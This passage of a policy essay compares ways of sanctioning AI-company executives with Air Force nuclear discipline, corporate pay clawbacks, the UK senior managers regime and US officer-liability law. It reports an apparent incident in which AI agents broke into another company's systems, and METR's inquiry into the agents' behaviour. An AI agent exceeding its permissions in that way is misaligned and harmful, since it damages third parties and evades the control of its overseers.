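Staff could force this because they were hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had since grown. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune. By contrast, nobody in the Air Force stood to lose money when Moseley left, and no rival organization was offering to hire his staff.

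The directors also argued their case badly. They gave no example of what Altman had concealed, so they were asking employees to believe an accusation they couldn't check about a leader they knew. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had read that on the first day.

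Accounts differ on how far this was a test of accountability for safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, that worries about product safety had not driven the decision, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month. The findings are hard to reconcile with Toner's account, and OpenAI never released the full review.

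A board may still be able to sanction a popular chief executive. OpenAI's directors went straight to dismissal, their most severe measure, which forced everyone else to take a side. A formal written censure with reasons would have given employees much less cause to leave. Boards in other industries have cut executives' pay, though that would have meant little to Altman, who then held no OpenAI shares and had a small salary.

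### The three dismissed researchers

People in a company can sanction those below them much more easily than those above them. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff, none of whom was an executive. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

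OpenAI said an investigation had found that the dismissed safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not publish any of them. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

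The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. They denied leaking worries about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job to do. Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the researchers had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

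Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The reasons Korbak and Wang report are quite different, which fits OpenAI's claim of several separate violations but makes it odd that the company dismissed all three together. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, including the privacy of other employees, but the accused have asked for a public argument and the company has declined.

The procedure compares poorly with the Air Force's, which lets an officer see the specific allegation and reply before the decision is final. California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among those recipients. If Korbak's account is correct, talking to METR was riskier for him than going to the attorney general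 would have been.

### METR's remit and Admiral Donald's

The dismissals matter for executives because an inquiry depends on what staff are willing to say. OpenAI ran the main review of the incident itself, with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", as it announced on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The committee therefore oversaw an inquiry into events it had been supposed to supervise.

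METR's part was independent but small. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is at most 18 person-days on site. Donald's twenty investigators had nearly two months, or roughly 800 person-days.

The bigger difference between Donald and METR is the question each had to answer. Gates asked Donald what had gone wrong, and Donald was free to say who should be held accountable. METR studied what the agents did and why. It explained in its summary that earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope. Redwood Research gives a wider range of dates than OpenAI's request did. That range starts on 26 June and so includes the alert of 27 June, but METR's remit did not include judging the managers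 who responded to the alert.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents risk making the company's defence for it, because managers had designed the environment in which the agents acted and chosen to keep it running. This is a fair criticism of the inquiries as a group, but less fair to METR, which was studying a question that engineers badly need answered and took no payment for the work.

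METR's work was more open than Donald's, because the public cannot read his chapter on accountability. METR published a 91-page report and stated that the text noted anything OpenAI had removed that was important to the report's conclusions. But Gates had Donald's full text and could act on it, whereas METR's readers could only form an opinion.

METR has since called for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, in inquiries that could take months. Interviews are the most relevant to executives, because only staff can say what they told their managers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted companies to grant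 the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. If companies don't, the commenter thought lawmakers should consider compelling it for serious incidents. Compelled access would come much closer to Donald's position, since the company would no longer choose what investigators could examine.

### Whether any executive has paid

By early December 2026, no AI developer had publicly announced a sanction against an executive over that year's incidents, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which made its disclosures in October. None of the legal actions had led to a sanction either.

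Two events at OpenAI could look like sanctions but probably were not. Its head of safety systems left, but had announced the departure days before the break-in, according to Not For Private Gain. The company also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported that this happened days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, amid a wave of executive departures, while *OpenAI Report Card* places it just before the incident. Disbanding a safety team would be a strange way to punish poor safety oversight, and the company did not describe it as discipline.

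OpenAI or Anthropic may have privately cut someone's bonus or reassigned someone. A private sanction might work on the person who receives it, but other executives don't learn from it what their board expects, and the public has no reason to believe that anyone was held accountable. In 2008 the Air Force published six generals' names and failings about six months after the nose cones were returned. By early December, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's own disclosure, so it could still act as quickly, though nothing it has published suggests that it will.

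### Generals dismissed without a stated failing

The danger of the military's power to remove leaders is that it can be used without naming a fault, as has happened repeatedly in the United States since 2025. On 21 February that year, President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, less than 17 months into a four-year term. Trump thanked him and named no failing. The same evening, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the Navy's top admiral, Lisa Franchetti, and the Air Force's second most senior general, James Slife, without giving a specific fault in either case. Five former defense secretaries, including Republican and Democratic appointees, wrote to Congress asking for hearings.

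In August Hegseth removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two months earlier the press had obtained the agency's preliminary assessment that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, although Trump had said they obliterated it. The official explanation for Kruse's removal was loss of confidence, the same phrase the Air Force used when it relieved Westa at Minot in 2009. Westa's wing had failed inspections, while Kruse's agency may only have reported something unwelcome, and outsiders cannot distinguish the two cases by the official explanation.

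This is a serious objection to giving anyone a similar power over AI executives. A chief executive could use it against a head of safety who keeps delaying releases, and investors could press a board to use it against a cautious chief executive. If a government held the power, it could remove the leaders of companies that criticised it. The three OpenAI researchers say that something close to the first case has already happened, several levels lower in the company.

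The Air Force's letters of 2008 were safer than the dismissals of 2025 because Donley and Schwartz stated each general's position and what the general had done wrong. Critics could compare those statements with Donald's findings and argue that a general had been treated too harshly or too gently. The 2026 bills would require notice to Congress when some generals are removed, but there is no equivalent for the head of safety at an AI developer. The public may learn of that person's removal only from a social media post.

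## The nearest civilian equivalents

When civilian executives fail at oversight, boards can cut their pay, UK financial regulators can fine them personally, shareholders can sue them in Delaware, and American courts can convict them of violations they took no part in. AI executives can already face pay cuts and Delaware suits. Personal fines like the UK's would require a new law, and careless AI testing usually isn't an offence that could be prosecuted.

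### Bonus cuts at Microsoft and Qantas

A board can reduce an executive's bonus, cancel shares it has promised but not yet handed over (a forfeiture), or take back pay the executive has already received (a clawback). Reducing the bonus is easiest because boards usually have discretion over it. A clawback generally needs a term in the executive's contract or a company policy.

Chinese hackers got into US officials' accounts through Microsoft's systems in 2023, and Russian hackers later got into the accounts of Microsoft's leaders (Fortune, 2024). A federal panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded in spring 2024 that the Chinese intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

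That autumn Microsoft disclosed that it had halved the bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* sets out the calculation. Financial results counted for 70 percent of the bonus and came in at 138 percent of target. Operational performance counted for 30 percent, and the board scored it at 152 percent. The formula therefore gave Nadella about 142 percent of his target bonus, or $10.66 million. He asked the board to depart from the formula to reflect his personal accountability for security, and it paid him $5.2 million.

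The cut took a large share of his bonus but only about 6.5 percent of his total pay for the year, which would otherwise have been about $84.5 million. He still received more than $79 million, about $71.2 million of it in stock, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He had received about $48.5 million the year before.

This is hard to call a sanction. Nadella proposed it himself, and the directors who approved it praised his "exceptional leadership" and found no fault with him. They had scored his operational performance well above target in the same year that a federal panel criticised Microsoft's security. More usefully, the company added a cybersecurity category to executives' performance reviews from the following year, so that a security failure could reduce an executive's bonus even if the executive didn't propose it.

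The Australian airline Qantas moved faster. It detected an attack on a customer database on 30 June 2025, and by early September it had cut its top executives' pay by A$800,000 (about $522,000). Its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, lost A$250,000 and five other executives lost a combined A$550,000, according to Bloomberg's *Qantas CEO, Top Executives Lose $522,000 in Pay for Cyberattack* (2025). Hudson's total pay still rose from A$4.38 million to A$6.31 million, and the cut was about 4 percent of what she would otherwise have received.

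RTÉ (2025) reported that short-term bonuses were cut by 15 percent. But the South China Morning Post's *Australia’s Qantas Airways penalises CEO over data breach with bonus cut* put Hudson's bonus at A$2.04 million after the cut, so she lost about 11 percent. The 15 was probably the number of points deducted from the executives' bonus score.

Qantas made the cuts before the investigations had finished and explained them as "shared accountability". That is much closer to Battema's broad version of leadership responsibility than to Schwartz's complaint that particular officers had not done enough, because nobody had yet established who had done too little. This seems fair enough for a loss of 4 percent. But when a company docks its whole top team together, nobody outside learns whose area failed, whereas the Air Force published a failing for each general.

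The sums were also small compared with military penalties. The lieutenant colonel who retired as a major stood to lose over $300,000, by his lawyer's estimate. That was nearly twice what Hudson lost, and the officer had a far smaller income.

### Wells Fargo's clawbacks

The board of Wells Fargo, an American bank, took enough money from its executives to hurt them financially. Branch staff under heavy sales targets had opened up to two million accounts that customers may not have authorised, and in September 2016 the authorities fined the bank $185 million. At a Senate hearing that month, senators attacked its chief executive, John Stumpf, because the bank had fired 5,300 employees over five years but had not yet punished any top executives.

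A week later Stumpf agreed to forfeit shares worth about $41 million and go without salary while the board investigated, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo CEO to Forfeit $41 Million Amid Independent Investigation* (2016). Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, forfeited $19 million. Romanek (2016) pointed out in *The Wells Fargo Clawback* that the board had gone further than its clawback policy required.

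The investigation took about six months. The board's lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. In April 2017 the board took another $28 million from Stumpf and about $47 million in stock options from Tolstedt. Wells Fargo (2017) put the total at about $69 million for Stumpf, $67 million for Tolstedt and over $180 million for all the executives involved.

The investigators mainly faulted Stumpf for being "too slow to investigate or critically challenge" the sales practices, the same kind of omission the Air Force cited in 2008. Tolstedt's conduct was worse, because she resisted scrutiny and played down the problem when she had to report it. The board changed her departure to a dismissal for cause. She later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, so only Stumpf's clawback is a useful example of punishing weak oversight. Even his clawback came after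 the bank's staff had broken the law, and only once a fine and a Senate hearing had embarrassed the directors.

| Company | Leader | What the leader lost | Compared with pay | Did the board find personal fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | Nadella | $5.46 million of bonus | About 6.5 percent of the year's pay | No |
| Qantas, 2025 | Hudson | A$250,000 of bonus | About 4 percent of the year's pay | No; it cited shared accountability |
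| Wells Fargo, 2016–17 | Stumpf | About $69 million in share awards | About three and a half times his 2015 pay of $19.3 million | Yes; too slow to investigate |

An AI developer's board could do any of this now if its contracts allow it. US stock-exchange rules already require listed companies to recover bonuses based on misstated accounts, even from executives who were not to blame. No such rule covers safety, so a developer would have to write its own. That rule would work best if it targeted unvested shares, because an executive with hundreds of millions of dollars in stock won't much miss a bonus. A pay cut would achieve nothing against Mark Zuckerberg, who takes a salary of one dollar and controls Meta's votes.

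### The UK senior managers regime

The UK's senior managers regime assigns each key function at a financial firm to a named person whom regulators can penalise. The government introduced it in 2016, after a banking crisis for which very few senior bankers had been personally penalised. Firms must give the regulator a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, so that it knows whom to question if something goes wrong. Admiral Hyman Rickover wanted the Navy to be able to identify the person responsible for a failure in much the same way.

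When a firm breaks a rule, a regulator can act against a manager who failed to take the steps that a person in that post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The regulator has to prove this failure on the balance of probabilities, which is the same as the Air Force's preponderance standard. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped this before it took effect. Unlike an Air Force officer, the manager can take the case to an independent tribunal before the penalty is final.

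TSB's failed computer migration is a good example. In April 2018 the bank, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved its services onto a new platform from SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish owner. Online, telephone and branch services broke down almost immediately, affecting all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers. TSB needed at least eight months to fix everything.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explains what he did wrong. Parts of the new platform had gone live in the preceding months and run into trouble, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent a letter saying it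 was confident, but some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described what SABIS and its suppliers expected to do, not what they had done. Abarca vouched for SABIS's readiness in a single paragraph of a memo recommending that the move go ahead. He did not attach the letter, and the board never saw it.

The regulator found nothing deliberate, reckless or dishonest in this, and acknowledged that Abarca had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15 percent of his £777,357 income for the year. He settled early and paid £81,620, about a tenth of that income.

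Abarca meets all four conditions drawn from the 2008 cases. He had an assigned area, the authority to demand better evidence, warnings from the earlier trouble, and two and a half years in the post. But his fine came almost five years after the failure, whereas Donley and Schwartz decided the generals' cases in six months.

The regulator fined Abarca for not ensuring that TSB followed the regulator's rules, so the case depended on a breach by the bank. That condition is easily met, because one of the rules TSB broke requires a bank to conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence, and almost any serious oversight failure breaches it. Senior managers also owe a personal duty of skill and care. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for breaching that duty by trying to identify a whistleblower, and the Barclays board cut his bonus by £500,000.

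AI developers have no general duty of this kind to a regulator. If California or the UK copied the statements of responsibilities without the duty of care, it would know whom to question about a careless test but have little to charge that person with. The statements might still be worth having on their own. One on file at OpenAI before May 2026 would have shown which executive was in charge of the testing environment.

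#### The 2026 reforms

The UK is loosening the regime. In April 2026 HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced that the government would repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and leave regulators to set the requirements. The government would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The stated aim is to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust. Most of the regulators' first changes took effect on 24 April, according to *PS26/6* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the industry's conduct regulator.

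The rest needs legislation, which the government included in the Financial Services and Markets Bill (HFW, *Key update on SM&CR reforms*, 2026). The bill was in the House of Commons in late November (UK Parliament, 2026). In October regulators opened consultations on a second round of changes. These would end formal certification, the annual fitness check on staff below senior manager, for about 139,000 people and save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). Far fewer roles would face enhanced checks (Bank of England, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026).

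Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned about letting companies vet their own appointments. But the reforms keep the power that matters for AI, the power to fine someone like Abarca after they are appointed.

Several financial firms told HM Treasury that the UK's individual accountability rules put off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. Firms have an interest in saying so, but the complaint would apply strongly to AI developers. The people who can run safety at an AI developer are far fewer than bank executives, and most of them could work in another country.

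#### Extending the regime to AI

The Treasury's reforms do not extend the regime to AI developers. Within finance, regulators considered creating a separate senior-manager responsibility for AI but decided against it, so the manager of each business area answers for the AI used there (Corporate Compliance Insights).

In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's AI safeguards, including liability and redress. The UK already has a narrow precedent for technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who answers for the information it supplies. That manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company withholding or falsifying that information. A similar rule for AI companies might be a sensible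 first step, given Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public material.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets the duties their directors and officers owe them. One is the duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks and respond to warnings.

The duty comes from a case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after federal charges over payments to doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them, but he called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult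 theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Delaware's Supreme Court later settled on two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail completely to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. In both cases, they breach the duty only if they knew they were not doing their job.

Shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee a company nearly always lost until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests for years, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that its managers dealt with sanitation. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made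 only ice cream, and its directors needed their own way to learn about problems.

Boeing's shareholders relied on the same reasoning after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the shareholders alleged that it treated the first crash mainly as a publicity and legal problem. A judge allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The Blue Bell case also ended in a settlement, so neither court ruled that a director had breached the duty.

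The ruling most relevant to AI executives came in January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers owe the duty of oversight too. Shareholders of McDonald's had sued David Fairhurst, its former head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster reasoned that officers must watch for warnings in their own areas and report them upwards. Gates took a similar view of the generals. An AI developer's head of safety testing would owe the duty for testing, though probably not for finance.

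#### Why bad faith is so hard to prove

Officers, like directors, breach the duty of oversight only if they act in bad faith, but most bad oversight is merely careless. A board might hear about model testing every quarter, accept reassuring slides and ask no hard questions. Its directors would have monitored the risk badly, but because they had made an effort, a suit would almost certainly fail.

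SolarWinds is the most discouraging example. Russian hackers used the company's software to break into its customers, including US government agencies, in an attack discovered in December 2020. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before. A Delaware judge plainly thought the oversight had been poor but dismissed the suit in 2022. Two board committees had been responsible for the risk, and the shareholders could not show that the directors had acted in bad faith or that the company had broken a law on cybersecurity.

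The six generals of 2008 would probably all have won under this standard. Missing a problem that one "should have known" about is not bad faith, and doing too little about a known fault is bad faith only if the officer knew at the time that it fell short of the duty.

There is a good reason to set such a high standard for directors. They work part-time and must pay for mistakes themselves if insurance fails, so careful people would refuse to serve if they were liable for every lapse. That reason is much weaker for a full-time, highly paid executive who runs one area, but Laster applied the bad-faith requirement to officers as well.

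Procedural rules also protect executives. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they show that too many directors are compromised to decide fairly. In March 2023 Laster found that McDonald's directors had responded to the harassment problem in good faith. The decision whether to pursue Fairhurst was therefore theirs, and the shareholders' case against him ended.

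OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, so its shareholders could hardly argue that it had no reporting system. They would have to show that warnings reached the directors in May or June and that the directors knowingly ignored them. An executive who heard that faster testing meant skipping checks, and kept this from the board, would be at greater risk of liability than the directors.

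SB 53 slightly helps shareholders who sue directors. Delaware judges are far more willing to find bad faith when a company broke the law than when it took a bad risk, and since January a large developer that ignores its own safety framework breaks the law. The board committees promised in the Joint Commitment could instead help directors, by giving them evidence that they were monitoring the company.

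### Responsible corporate officers

The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American criminal law is harsher than anything the Air Force used in 2008. Under it, a court can convict an executive of a company's offence even if the executive did not know about it and was not personally careless.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and sold them on. It shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded, which is a crime under federal food and drug law. A jury acquitted the company and convicted Dotterweich, who had no personal part in the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 by five votes to four. The majority thought it better to put the hardship on people who could at least inform themselves about the danger than on a public that could do nothing.

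In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Court spelled out the test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Court ruled that he could be convicted simply because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and he had not done so. His only real defence would have been that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. A conviction doesn't require a prior warning, although inspectors had written to Park in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia.

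Two of the four conditions, area and authority, are therefore sufficient under *Park*. The penalty in that case was $250, but others have been punished more heavily. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers in 2007, paid $34.5 million between them and lost the right to do business with federal health programmes for years. A father and son who ran an egg company each got three months in jail over a 2010 salmonella outbreak. Blue Bell's former chief executive was convicted of a food-law misdemeanour under a plea deal and paid a $100,000 fine over the company's listeria outbreak, which also led to a Delaware suit.

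However, the doctrine applies only when the company has committed an offence that requires no guilty intent, such as selling contaminated food. The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are civil and apply to developers. California's computer-crime statute requires knowledge, and the doctrine would not replace proof of it.

The federal Clean Water Act makes negligent pollution a crime and explicitly covers responsible corporate officers, so prosecutors could more easily convict an AI executive over water pollution from a data centre than over AI agents that broke into another company's systems. Prosecutors could also use the food and drug law if a developer sold an unsafe model as a medical device.

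Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, has experience of that law. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he wrote that personal legal responsibility had made him look for risks not on any checklist, and argued that AI leaders should bear it too. He has money in Anthropic and xAI, so he is not obviously hostile to the industry. He would penalise leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund safety teams, ignore their warnings or hide problems, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. His proposal is milder than *Park*, since he explicitly does not want to punish executives for every failure.

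### The measures side by side

None of the civilian measures combines the three distinctive features of the 2008 letters: a low threshold of fault, a modest penalty and a published account of each general's failing. An AI developer's board could do nearly the same without a change in the law by cutting the responsible executive's share award and publishing a paragraph on what that person failed to do.

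| | Company pay cut or clawback | UK senior managers regime | Delaware duty of oversight | Responsible corporate officer | Air Force reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it? | The board | A financial regulator | A court, usually after shareholders sue | A criminal court | A superior officer |
| What fault does it need? | Whatever the board and the contract require | Failure to take reasonable steps | Bad faith | None beyond failing to prevent or correct the company's offence | A stated failing; no offence needed |
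| What proof? | No set standard | Balance of probabilities | Preponderance of the evidence, though most cases end before trial | Beyond reasonable doubt | Preponderance of the evidence |
| How public is it? | Listed companies disclose top executives' pay; private ones need not | Regulator normally publishes a notice naming the manager | Court filings are mostly public | Public conviction | Usually private; the Air Force published summaries in 2008 |
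| What does it cost the person? | From 4 percent of a year's pay to several years' pay | A fine, about a tenth of a year's income for Abarca; possibly a ban | Often nothing, because insurers pay | A fine, a criminal record, occasionally jail | Promotion prospects and possibly retirement rank |
| Can it reach an AI executive now? | Yes | No, unless the firm is a regulated financial one | Yes, at Delaware companies | Only for offences under other laws, such as pollution | No |

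## Whether sanctioning leaders improves safety

The practical argument for sanctioning leaders is that an executive who could lose a share award or a job over an unnoticed weakness has a reason to find it before it harms anyone. But sanctions could also have the opposite effect, because people who fear punishment hide problems, and a boss who fears it may prefer not to hear about them. Both effects can occur in the same organisation, so it matters which is larger under each kind of sanction.

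### The Air Force after the reprimands

Besides disciplining fifteen officers, Donley and Schwartz made large changes to how the Air Force managed its nuclear forces. By September 2009 the Air Force had created Global Strike Command for its nuclear bombers and missiles, and a headquarters directorate for nuclear matters, each under a general, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009). The Air Force also inspected its nuclear units more often and more strictly. The main test is the nuclear surety inspection, which checks whether a unit keeps its weapons safe, secure and under control.

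Three missile units and two bomber units failed nuclear inspections in 2008, The Washington Times (2009) reported, and some of those failures came in November and December, after the letters had gone out. Minot's bomb wing did so badly in 2009 that Westa lost his command. That November, inspectors rated two more wings unsatisfactory, both at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *Nuclear Surety Inspection Finds Two Wings Unsatisfactory* (2009).

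Burg, who had kept command of the missile bases, pointed out in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force efforts put nuclear surety back on track* that the standards for passing had never changed but that the service now applied them very differently. A unit with the same habits might have passed in 2006 and failed in 2009, so the failures don't show that the units were getting worse.

Some evidence suggests that people had begun to look harder for problems. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*, a summary of a 2011 report by Welch's task force, that requests for engineering help with the missiles' reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads, rose from 100 in 2007 to 1,100 in 2010. Maintenance crews may have started raising doubts they used to keep to themselves. But Kristensen lists the rise among signs that the force was short of resources, and old equipment would also increase requests.

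Welch's task force judged that the measures taken after 2008 had restored high standards of professionalism and discipline, but found that some had become counterproductive. Inspections were so frequent that units had no time to fix the faults inspectors found, and in Europe 80 or 90 inspectors might inspect a unit of fewer than 150 people.

The task force visited the nuclear forces again between August and December 2012. The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013) described them as professional, disciplined and committed, with better morale than in 2010. At the time of the visits, some of the launch officers had been cheating on their monthly exams for about a year.

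### Cheating at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, home to the 341st Missile Wing and its 150 Minuteman missiles, failed a surety inspection in August 2013. Its security troops could not show that they knew how to recapture a nuclear weapon, and the inspectors blamed too little training and unspecified faults in "leadership culture", according to Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014).

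Colonel Robert Stanley, the wing commander, relieved the head of his security group of command that month. According to the 341st Missile Wing's *Malmstrom group commander relieved of command* (2013), the failed inspection was not the reason, but Stanley needed full confidence in his commanders before the re-inspection.

The cheating came to light by chance in January 2014. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) recounts that agents investigating drug use found test answers on airmen's phones. Four officers had been sharing answers, in some cases since November 2011. None of those who cheated needed help to pass. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so anything below 100 felt like failure. Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force's top civilian, called this "a very terrible irony" (Garamone, *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*).

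The inquiry eventually covered 100 officers and cleared nine of them. In March 2014 the Air Force removed nine leaders: the head of the operations group and his deputy, four squadron commanders, two directors of operations and the officer in charge of standards. Stanley resigned. According to the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), none of the ten had taken part in the cheating, but all had failed to supervise their crews adequately. Schwartz had said almost exactly the same about the officers disciplined in 2008.

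Investigators concluded that no commander had known about the specific forms of cheating. But in a survey for the investigation, 60.2 percent of crew members agreed at least to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*. One crew member told investigators that leaders pretended the cheating wasn't happening, and a squadron commander whose crews all score 100 has an obvious motive not to ask how they do it.

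Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Global Strike Command, said at the briefing that "a marked fear of failure" had kept airmen from identifying and correcting their weaknesses. He also said he had found no cheating at the other missile bases. When reporters pressed him, he explained that he had asked every crew member to declare any knowledge of cheating under the programme that certifies people to work with nuclear weapons, and nobody outside Malmstrom had declared any. But an officer who admitted knowing about cheating could have lost that certification, so the lack of declarations is weak evidence that nobody cheated at the other bases.

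### What the 2014 reviews found

Chuck Hagel, then the defense secretary, ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey, led the outside one. Their report (Department of Defense, 2014) gives the best support for the view that people hide problems when they are afraid. Welch and Harvey wrote that leaders at all levels wanted the mission to succeed but had allowed "a climate of fear" to develop. They concluded that these leaders had created more risk than they avoided by treating the smallest slip like a major failure.

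The inspections made this worse. Minot's missile wing went through 32 inspections and similar exercises in 2013, which took up more than 100 days. A senior sergeant complained that people spent more time proving they did the job properly than doing it.

The Defense Department had already stopped requiring most of the excessive record-keeping in the programme that screens nuclear staff, yet Welch and Harvey could not find a commander who had stopped doing it. Most of the commanders admitted they kept the records to defend themselves against inspectors. The threat of sanctions made them work harder at protecting themselves, which is especially relevant to anyone who hopes to make executives more careful by threatening them.

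The internal review is classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) describes known problems that went unfixed for so long that people reported them less and less, problems that everyone in the field knew about but nobody reported to the leadership, and fixes that made things worse. It also reports that the Air Force had not clearly distinguished accountability from perfection.

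Welch and Harvey still supported accountability. They called the responses of 2007 and 2008 "appropriate and necessary", credited them with improvements and thought that attention had faded too soon. They recommended that commanders respond to errors by correcting people rather than punishing them. They also wanted Hagel to hold senior leaders accountable for carrying out the reforms. These recommendations are compatible, because a sergeant who turns the wrong valve has failed in a different way from a general who ignores ten reports of sticking valves.

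### The record since 2014

The Air Force sometimes corrected people instead of punishing them. In May 2014 a maintenance crew in Wyoming did $1.8 million of damage to a Minuteman missile after the team chief took a step that was not in the instructions. Air Force Global Strike Command withdrew the certification of all three crew members, retrained them and put them back to work. However, the accident happened during the Pentagon's review, and the Air Force announced it only after the review ended, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Mishap Withheld* noted.

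The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed up on the reviews for several years. The Defense Department had split their 175 recommendations into 247 tasks. In the 14 months to May 2021, it closed nine tasks and proposed closing 11 more, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021). For many of the recommendations about security troops, officials measured progress with surveys of morale and leadership in the units. GAO judged the surveys from 2014 to 2019 unreliable for this purpose because they had data-entry errors, missing data and low response rates. So seven years after the reviews, the department could not show whether the culture of its nuclear security forces had improved.

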